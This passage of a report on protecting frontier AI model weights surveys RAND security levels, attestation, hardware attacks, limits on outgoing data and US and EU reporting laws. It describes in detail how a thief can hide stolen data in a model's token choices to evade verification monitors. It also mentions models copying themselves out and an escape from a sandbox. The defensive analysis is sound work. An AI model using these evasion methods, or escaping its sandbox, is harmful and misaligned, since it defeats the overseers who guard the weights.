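In 2024 RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Later work comes closer to being both. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. Only 29 vectors score above 1 for OC3 in the 2024 table, so RAND has either revised its assessment or used a different threshold.

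RAND designed the controls for developers to introduce step by step, with a target of six to 12 months. If that is realistic, a company that stays below SL3 for years can't blame a lack of time. But a developer that has to rebuild its research tools to work with restricted access to the weights could well take longer.

SL5 takes years of preparation. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, first draft, March 2026) therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and staff. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors it acknowledges, though it notes that this does not imply endorsement.

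In their design, the developer's research network has no connection to outside networks. It contains weight enclaves, each inside a single building, and programs can use the weights directly only within these enclaves. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Its links to the rest of the network are physically too slow for anyone to copy the weights out, so larger transfers require encrypted disks. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and people with the highest clearance work there in pairs.

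These measures might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange data by courier. It is also hard to see how a model on such a network could answer queries from the public, and in 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could continue inference at SL5 at all. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own research. The hospital that rents the triage assistant would gain little from it, because the hospital's copy would have to run somewhere else.

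Thiergart and colleagues also admit that they don't know whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in training data. Current accelerators fall short as well. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft treats AI models as possible insiders that might copy themselves out, but it leaves measures specific to that threat for a later version.

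The web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the project updated in June, has 43 controls, far fewer than the 262 for SL3. This is partly because they add to existing rules for high-security systems and partly because this first version concentrates on what a developer has to plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 needs many other controls. According to MATS, a research training programme that lists a member of the team, the project is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

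A thief who can't get the weights may still steal the knowledge behind them. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, listing 44 attack vectors and defining five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a developer that wants to protect its insights first has to secure its weights to a suitable level, then add further measures. The two levels need not match. A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights might reasonably aim for SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for its insights.

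The main method is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know a whole technique and how many devices hold it. At ISL4 and ISL5 this could mean isolated offices and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Thiergart argues that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Security and productivity conflict more for insights than for weights, because researchers have to discuss their methods every day but rarely need to copy a model.

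### What levels developers have reached

In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and others were much further behind.

The two judgements are compatible, since a company can be close to SL3 without meeting it, but they are not good evidence that security improved in between. Belfield offered no support for his statement, and Thiergart presented hers as her own estimate of something "not publicly stated anywhere". She was better placed to know because her project works with developers' security staff, but she was also arguing for more investment in security, which gave her a reason to stress the gap. Both estimates are now more than a year old.

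Developers' statements are difficult to compare with these estimates because their voluntary safety policies use their own scales, which often name the attackers that a model needs protection from. For example, a developer's claim to be secure against criminal groups may sound like SL3, but it promises less if it excludes the developer's own employees, because SL3 also covers insiders. In 2024, RAND found that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

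Outsiders can check few of these claims, because a full account of a company's defences would help attackers. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly publish everything. Standards don't necessarily solve this. The SL5 draft, for example, adapts the government's rules for secure buildings so that the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, approves the buildings.

Known incidents are limited evidence of how well companies protect model weights. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, although many people regard Google as a leader in security. He was the kind of insider that SL3 is supposed to stop, but a company may guard its weights more closely than its chip designs.

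### A list of controls or a result

RAND uses security levels in two ways. It defines an SL3 system by a result, as one that "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. It also sets an SL3 benchmark, which lists the measures that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum for that result.

The list is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether several people have to approve access to the weights, or whether the logs exist. But a company can have every item on the list and still fail to stop an attack. Incorrect configuration is one of the 38 attack vectors, and RAND estimates that attackers from OC3 upwards have a 40 to 60 percent chance of exploiting it at an average company. RAND also warns that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs.

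Results are much harder to observe. A developer that has detected no theft may be secure, may have missed a theft, or may never have faced a capable attacker. Tests provide some evidence at SL3, where RAND's benchmark calls for a well-funded elite team that knows the system's design and also tests what an insider could do. Such a team comes fairly close to a real OC3 operation. Nobody can rehearse an OC5 operation, with a thousand people and a billion dollars, and RAND words its claim for SL5 more weakly, saying that it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations.

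RAND's definition of SL4 also leaves unclear whether "likely" refers to one operation or to a year of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a system stopped 95 percent of such operations, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. Whether that system has reached SL4 depends on which meaning of "likely" applies.

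Attackers also improve. If AI tools give a lone hacker the abilities of a small syndicate, a company can keep all its controls in place and still lose the protection its security level is supposed to provide.

A level is therefore best treated as a claim about results, with the controls and tests as evidence for it. A developer making that claim also has to state which copy of which model it applies to and when the defences were last tested. RAND's benchmarks cover five settings, from the training cluster to a customer's own premises, and a developer may protect them very differently. If the hospital's vendor says it has reached SL3, the hospital should ask whether this includes the rented servers that run its triage assistant.

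## Tools that protect weights in storage and in use

Before a trained model can answer a customer's query, its weights move from disk, across a network, into a server's main memory and then into an accelerator's memory. A thief can copy them at any of these points. In the hospital example, the triage assistant's weights move from the developer's storage to accelerators in a cloud provider's building, where the provider's staff have physical access to the machines.

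### On the disk

Encryption makes a stolen drive or backup unreadable without the key. RAND recommends encrypting model weights both in storage and when they cross a network.

Encrypting the weights means the developer has to guard a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of terabytes of weights. Keeping the key on the same server as the weights would defeat the purpose, because an intruder would take both. In a common arrangement, a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key never leaves a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does its encryption internally. A server that needs the weights must request decryption of the data key from a key service, which checks the server's identity, records the request and can refuse it. If a cloud provider runs both the storage and the key service, it can in principle read the weights, so a developer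 that doesn't trust its provider has to run the key service itself.

A developer can encrypt only the copies of its weights that it knows about. RAND therefore recommends a central inventory of models in use. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A register records where each copy is, which key opens it and who is responsible for it, so that staff can delete old copies and question new ones.

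A watermark may reveal which registered copy of a model a stolen copy came from. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model to record the time and place of a copy. This took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 accelerator, and they could still read the code without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the code on purpose.

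### Who may open them

Under two-person approval, a request to copy or decrypt the weights takes effect only when a second authorised person confirms it. This stops a lone employee who has taken a bribe, or an intruder with one stolen password. It fails if two people collude, or if the second person approves everything out of habit. The key service must enforce the rule, or an administrator could bypass it. Approval suits rare events, such as moving a model to a new site. Servers that load weights many times a day must do so automatically, so the second person can only review the loading program in advance.

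For everyday work, a developer can put the weights behind a narrow interface, a program that accepts only a few commands, such as running a prompt or fine-tuning on a given dataset. Reviewers can check a few commands much more thoroughly than a general login that lets people run any code. The restriction most affects researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need data that a narrow interface would normally withhold.

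Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model runs, because the server has to decrypt them before an accelerator can calculate with them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights are then readable in the server's memory and on the links between its chips. The cloud provider's operating system or hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) could copy them.

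### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing uses hardware to close this gap. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never has. Nvidia's version extends the protection to the accelerator and encrypts its links to the processor and to other accelerators.

The developer still has to know that a distant machine really has this protection before sending it a key. Attestation provides the proof, in five steps:

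1. Measurement. As the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads. The accelerator does the same for its own firmware and settings. Changing the software changes the hash.
2. Signed report. The processor signs its measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for, and the accelerator signs a report of its own. A fresh random number from the developer goes into the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
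3. Check. The developer's key service verifies the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the software it has approved.
4. Release of the key. If everything matches, the service sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
5. Decryption in protected memory. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator over the encrypted link.

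Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the accelerator, and has full control over the accelerator's configuration. An intruder who takes over the inference engine through a bug is therefore already inside the protected area and can read the weights.

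The scheme also requires trusting the chips. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to prove facts about a model, assumes that the attacker controls the whole host machine but that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works correctly. It excludes physical attacks such as tapping the memory or swapping the accelerator.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, both with and without protection. The table shows the loss of throughput with protection on.

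| Work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Answering queries on one accelerator, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering queries on four accelerators, with tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering queries on eight accelerators, with tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering queries on one accelerator, with standard software and settings | 35–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The calculations run at full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. Each instruction that the processor sends to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test, a model needed 181 instructions to produce each token, and protection made it 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the instructions into one, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange encrypted data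 with each other.

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures. They left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine, and didn't test whether the protection works. Results on Nvidia's older H100 are worse for some uses. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 to 70 percent more throughput without protection when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of one accelerator, mainly because protection required encryption and decryption each time a model was loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected performance, although the larger of its two models reached its limit at a lower load when protected.

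This protection can take up a few percent of capacity for a developer that serves one large model around the clock, if its engineers tune the software. It may take up much more for a company that switches between many models on a few accelerators.

### Attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in the latest Intel and AMD processors. They put a small circuit between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker also has to compromise the machine's operating system kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but a dishonest cloud provider already controls the kernel.

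The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same location always encrypts to the same value. An observer can therefore gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to real ones. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers recovered secret keys this way, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

Anyone with a stolen attestation key can forge the signed report. The developer's key service would then accept it and send the data key to an unprotected machine. Nvidia's protection also fails, because it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. The researchers showed that they could use stolen keys to run AI workloads outside any protected area while appearing to run them inside one.

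Two attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory, came out a few weeks earlier: WireTap and Battering RAM. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM gave attackers access to protected data on Intel machines, and on AMD machines it bypassed a recent fix and let them plant backdoors. Experts have reviewed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference.

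Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD and Arm said the same about Battering RAM, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail. The vendors had already excluded physical attacks, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can open the server. The attacks matter less for a developer that owns and guards its data centres. The hospital's vendor, which rents its servers, has to rely on the provider's locks and guards as well as on the chips.

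Physical locks don't stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited flaws in another component to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Other researchers have used software to trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine accesses, without reading the contents. In its bulletin on *TDXRay*, AMD classes this technique as known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose memory use does not depend on secret data.

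Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because a server could calculate with encrypted weights without having the key. It is still far too slow to replace confidential computing for large models. Encrypted numbers take up much more space than ordinary ones, and each calculation adds noise that the computer must periodically remove. The outputs are also encrypted, so someone trustworthy has to hold a key to decrypt them.

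Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, let someone check that a computation was correct without repeating it. They solve a different problem, but their running time gives some idea of how slow advanced cryptography can be on models of this kind. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

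### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who gets past these defences still has to transfer the weights off site. A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, probably too little time for anyone to react.

Text answers need far less network capacity. Suppose a model's legitimate answers total 4 megabytes per second, or about 350 gigabytes a day, and the developer caps outgoing data at that rate. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 5.8 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, but customers would get no answers during that time. If the developer also inspected the traffic, and the thief could hide data in only 1 percent of it, copying the weights would take 579 days at 40 kilobytes per second.

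The result depends heavily on that 1 percent. Brown and colleagues assume up to 10 percent, because earlier researchers hid as many as five bits in each word of text. The result also depends on how far the thief can compress the weights. A thief can compress them further than developers do, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run quickly and further training can later repair the damage. Brown and colleagues claim that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times.

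| Outgoing data available to the thief | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| All of 4 MB/s | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10% of 4 MB/s | 58 days | 3.6 days | 14 hours |
| 1% of 4 MB/s | 579 days | 36 days | 5.8 days |

The evidence for the middle column is mixed. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a reduction of about 14 times. After repair training on a billion tokens, its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.5 bits fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, but that model had only a twentieth as much repair training. The claim of 100 times compression rests mainly on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights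 changed little under extreme compression, but Brown and colleagues didn't test whether it still gave good answers.

A slower theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief who needs 579 days succeeds 56 percent of the time, and one who needs 36 days succeeds 96 percent of the time. If the daily chance were 1 percent, the slower thief would almost always fail, but the faster one would still succeed about 70 percent of the time. A cap on outgoing data therefore helps a developer much more if the developer is good at detecting intruders.

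Defenders can use compression as well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses better than weights do, so a developer could compress its answers and lower the cap. If the answers shrank to a quarter of their size, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 23 days instead of 5.8. This would slow a thief who hides data in the choice of words much less, because compression preserves the words. The paper cites RAND and Anthropic for the idea of such caps, but those citations don't show how tight any developer's cap is.

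Capping outgoing data is harder when a system generates images and sound. Brown and colleagues estimate that one generated image contains 50 times as much data as ten pages of text. They suggest generating images and speech on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

Researchers also tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal, with less success. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues showed that a thief can largely undo the rearrangement in a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder.

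### Re-running a sample of the answers

To limit how much of the traffic a thief can use, a developer has to detect data hidden in ordinary sentences. Language models make it easy to hide data this way. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one at random. A thief who controls the server can instead choose among the plausible tokens himself. He could use one token to stand for 0 and another for 1, and the sentence would still read normally.

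A number called a seed determines the draw, so the same seed should produce the same text. Rinberg and colleagues use this to check whether a server's answers really came from the model. A separate machine logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server re-runs a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. Because of small rounding differences between runs, even an uncompromised server sometimes produces a different token when two candidates are nearly tied. In their experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way. The verification server therefore scores how likely an uncompromised server was to produce each token, and flags the improbable ones.

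Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most that any thief could send without being caught, rather than simulating a theft. They did this by counting how many different tokens the verification server would have accepted at each position. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 chat prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. In the example above, it would take at least 1,157 days, or 72 days if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

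False alarms are harder to judge because the abstract gives a rate below 1 percent and the introduction gives 0.01 percent. If the rate is per token, 1 percent would mean about five false alarms in a 500-token answer, while 0.01 percent would mean about one in every 20 such answers, which a security team could perhaps tolerate.

The extra computing should be modest. The verification server can process a finished answer in one pass, which typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as generating it would. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1 percent contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. These figures are estimates, not measurements of a system in service. Rinberg and colleagues do thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but they don't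 name the company.

The method needs complete, tamper-proof logs, a sample the thief can't predict, seeds he can't choose, and a verification server he hasn't also broken into. An intruder skilled enough to take over the main servers may well try to take over the verification server too. Such checks also reveal ordinary faults, which gives developers another reason to run them. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, presents a test that could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a server was running a cheaper, 4-bit version of the promised model.

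A patient thief can still spread stolen data so thinly that no single answer looks wrong. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine the evidence from many answers. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of it ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, provided that honest traffic continues to resemble the traffic used for calibration. A new mix of customers or a software update may require recalibration.

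They tested it on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. It always caught a thief who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. The 2025 method never caught this thief and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 method, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine evidence, and it was Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues who chose to raise an alarm at the first token in the most serious category.

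A thief who knows the seeds is much harder to catch, because he can see where two tokens are nearly tied and hide his data only there, where an honest server might also have produced a different token.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
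| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models vary more between honest runs, which makes hidden data harder to detect, but the thief can still get very little out. At roughly four bytes per token, the 4 MB/s in the example is a million tokens per second. If he hid 0.03 bits in each token, he would need almost 17 years to send 2 TB, or about a year if he compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size.

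Small secrets are easier to leak, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from a backup needs only the key. At the same rate, a 256-bit key fits into about 8,500 tokens, roughly a dozen pages of text.

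## What frontier developers must do to protect weights and report breaches

Until recently, developers could decide how well to guard their weights and whether to tell anyone about a theft. The European Union and three American states now have laws on both matters for companies that train the most capable models. The EU's requirements are in Article 55 of the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template, with Illinois closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

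The EU column in the table applies to developers that have signed the Code. The row on triggers covers only incidents in which someone gains access to the weights.

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | Reporting: developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. Security: those that also have revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
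| What they must protect | The model and its physical infrastructure, with the most detailed measures for unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights |
| Describe security or have it | Have it | Describe it, and follow the description | Describe it, and follow the description | Describe it, and follow the description |
| What triggers a report | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Access, alteration or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | As in California | As in California |
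| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Date of effect | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the security description |

The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used in training. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's, which the European Commission is reviewing. The three states also apply a revenue test, which the EU does not, so a start-up with a very capable model and few sales has to report incidents but needs no security plan, even though its weights would be just as useful to a thief. New York first defined large developers by computing power, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it switched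 to California's revenue test when it amended the law in 2026. Under the amended law, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missed report only from a large developer, so the reporting duty is hard to enforce against smaller ones.

### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 requires a provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the text, *Article 55*, says these duties apply from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

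The Act does not define "adequate", which is why the Code matters. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission has confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that does not adhere to the Code must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so, according to the text of the Act in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

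The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out the security duties in Commitment 6. Signatories commit to protecting a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, so it would cover the model behind a hospital's triage assistant but not the software that connects it to patients' records. That software falls under other rules, including the AI Act's security duty for high-risk systems.

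Each signatory must first set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given its models' current and likely near-term capabilities. The required minimum resembles RAND's OC3 class, which includes crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. The Code doesn't require protection against foreign intelligence services in every case, but a developer whose model could help design a weapon would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

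A developer therefore chooses, within limits, which adversary to defend against. This lets the Code cover companies with very different models and avoids fixing a security level that may soon be out of date, but two signatories can both meet their goals with very different security. The chapter narrows this gap a little by stating that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

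### Appendix 4, objective by objective

Appendix 4 of the Code divides the Security Goal into objectives and gives a measure for each. A signatory can use a different measure, for example because its computers are set up differently, as long as it achieves the same objective. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

The first group is ordinary corporate security. Multifactor authentication, strong passwords and separate guest networks keep strangers off the network. Email filters and rules on removable media reduce the risk from fraudulent messages and infected USB sticks, and regular updates close known software flaws. The next three groups concern the weights, the software that can access them, and insiders.

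| Objective | Measure in Appendix 4 |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of devices and locations |
| Prevent copying to devices the developer doesn't manage | Access controls on every device that stores weights, with alerts |
| Protect weights in transit and in storage | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
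| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain data |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing with attestation, as appropriate |
| Prevent physical access to the machines | Entry only for staff who need it, and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices |
| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorisation of each person and program, with a check at least every six months |
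| Find flaws and leaks in that software | Review by a security team, automated review, or both |
| Make exfiltration harder | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| Limit the harm from insiders and hijacked accounts | Fewer people with access outside the hardened interfaces |
| Keep out people who seek a job in order to steal | Background checks on staff and contractors who could reach the weights |
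| Make staff alert to insiders | Training in how to recognise and report them |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes around the model |
| Prevent sabotage of training | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |

The last group of measures tests whether the others work. Outside experts review the defences, attack teams try to get past the network controls and the locks, and bug bounties encourage the public to test the interfaces. Integrity tests of staff check the measures against insiders. The developer must also run tools that detect intruders and have a team that responds to alarms.

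The Code's list combines measures from different RAND security levels. RAND expects restricted interfaces and a register of weight copies by SL3, but confidential computing only at SL4. The Code asks for confidential computing "as appropriate", so a signatory with a modest Security Goal may be able to leave it out.

Some of the pairings in the table are weaker than they look. Confidential computing is supposed to protect weights in use, but the TEE.fail attack in 2025 showed that someone who can open the server may be able to defeat it. A developer that relies on it therefore also needs the measure on physical access, and if it rents its servers, it has to secure that measure in its contract with the cloud provider. Sandboxes can also fail, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models escaped through a software flaw.

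The Code gives no figure for the cap on output rate, and a single figure would not suit every developer. The same cap can delay a thief for days or for more than a year, depending on how much of the traffic the thief can use. An assessor therefore has to consider the cap together with the developer's monitoring of the traffic.

### Why weaker models are exempt

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption exists because the Code is about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to the public. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model, because he could download the better one for free. Money spent on protecting the weaker model would be better spent on protecting the developer's strongest one.

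The reasoning is sound for theft by someone who wants general capability, but it overlooks differences in specific abilities. A model that is worse than a published one at mathematics and programming may still be better at designing proteins, and a developer that compared only average test scores would wrongly exempt it. It would be sensible to compare each dangerous ability separately.

The argument also works only for confidentiality. If the triage assistant's model is weaker than one on a public website, a thief would have little use for its general abilities. But an intruder who altered the weights could still harm patients, and the fine-tuned version may contain traces of the hospital's notes. The exemption leaves duties under data protection law and other security rules in place, but it removes the only commitment in this chapter specifically about keeping intruders away from the model.

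When a developer releases the weights of a very capable model, Commitment 6 immediately stops applying to every less capable closed model, including those of other companies. The state laws contain no such exemption, so a large developer's security plan must cover its frontier models even if better ones are free to download.

### Describing security in the three states

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties under the Californian law: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover the security of model weights, a requirement also found in New York and Illinois.

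The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same words but requires the developer to describe its methods "in detail".

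These laws set no minimum level of security. A developer that promises passwords and annual training, and delivers both, has followed its framework, while one that promises to withstand foreign intelligence services and falls slightly short has broken the law, even though its weights are far safer. A cautious company lawyer would therefore recommend modest, vague promises.

Other parts of the laws have the opposite effect. The developer must also describe how it reduces the catastrophic risks its assessments reveal, and the laws define these to include risks from storing a model. If an assessment finds that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon, the developer can hardly omit the consequences of theft from its framework. It must review the framework every year, and if it materially weakens the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.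 Customers and journalists can then compare companies, although a developer may redact details that would help an attacker.

The New York and Illinois laws do not define "unreleased". It could describe weights that the developer has not published, or the weights of a model that it has not yet launched. On the second reading, the duty would end at launch, just as the developer began copying the model to data centres in many regions. The first reading is more natural, because "model weight" is a defined term and "unreleased" therefore describes the weights. But both laws also require developers to publish the "release date of the frontier model", where "release" evidently means launch. The Code avoids this ambiguity because its protection lasts until the weights are available for download.

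The framework item is also narrower than the incident definition, because it covers modification and transfer of the weights but not access to them. Its wording would not cover an intruder who ran an unreleased model on the developer's own servers without moving or changing the weights. Neither law's item mentions code or research methods, so neither covers the theft of a developer's know-how.

### A theft that hurts nobody

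Suppose an outsider uses a stolen password to enter a developer's servers on 1 March 2027. The developer is a large American company that also sells its models in Europe and has signed the Code. The intruder copies the weights of the company's newest model, which is not yet on sale and is more capable than any published model. A monitoring tool raises an alarm on 20 March. By 24 March the security team has good reason to believe the weights were copied. An outside investigator confirms this on 3 April, by which time nobody has been hurt.

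Under the Code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer must report it within five days of becoming aware of it. Reasonable suspicion counts as awareness, so the five days probably start on 24 March, and the first report must reach the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by 29 March. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

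The clear duty to report a harmless theft of a model comes from the Code, which is voluntary. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which Article 3 defines by their consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A developer that has not signed the Code might therefore argue that it has nothing to report. The Commission could reply that the theft of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property, although the developer still has the model.

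In California, a developer must report a breach of its model weights only if the breach results in death or bodily injury. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists unauthorised access to weights, and their alteration or exfiltration, first among critical safety incidents, but the text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, includes that condition in its definition.

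New York and Illinois have the same condition. Their shorter deadline makes no difference, because 72 hours from an event that doesn't count is still never. Both laws list three other kinds of critical safety incident, and none of them fits:

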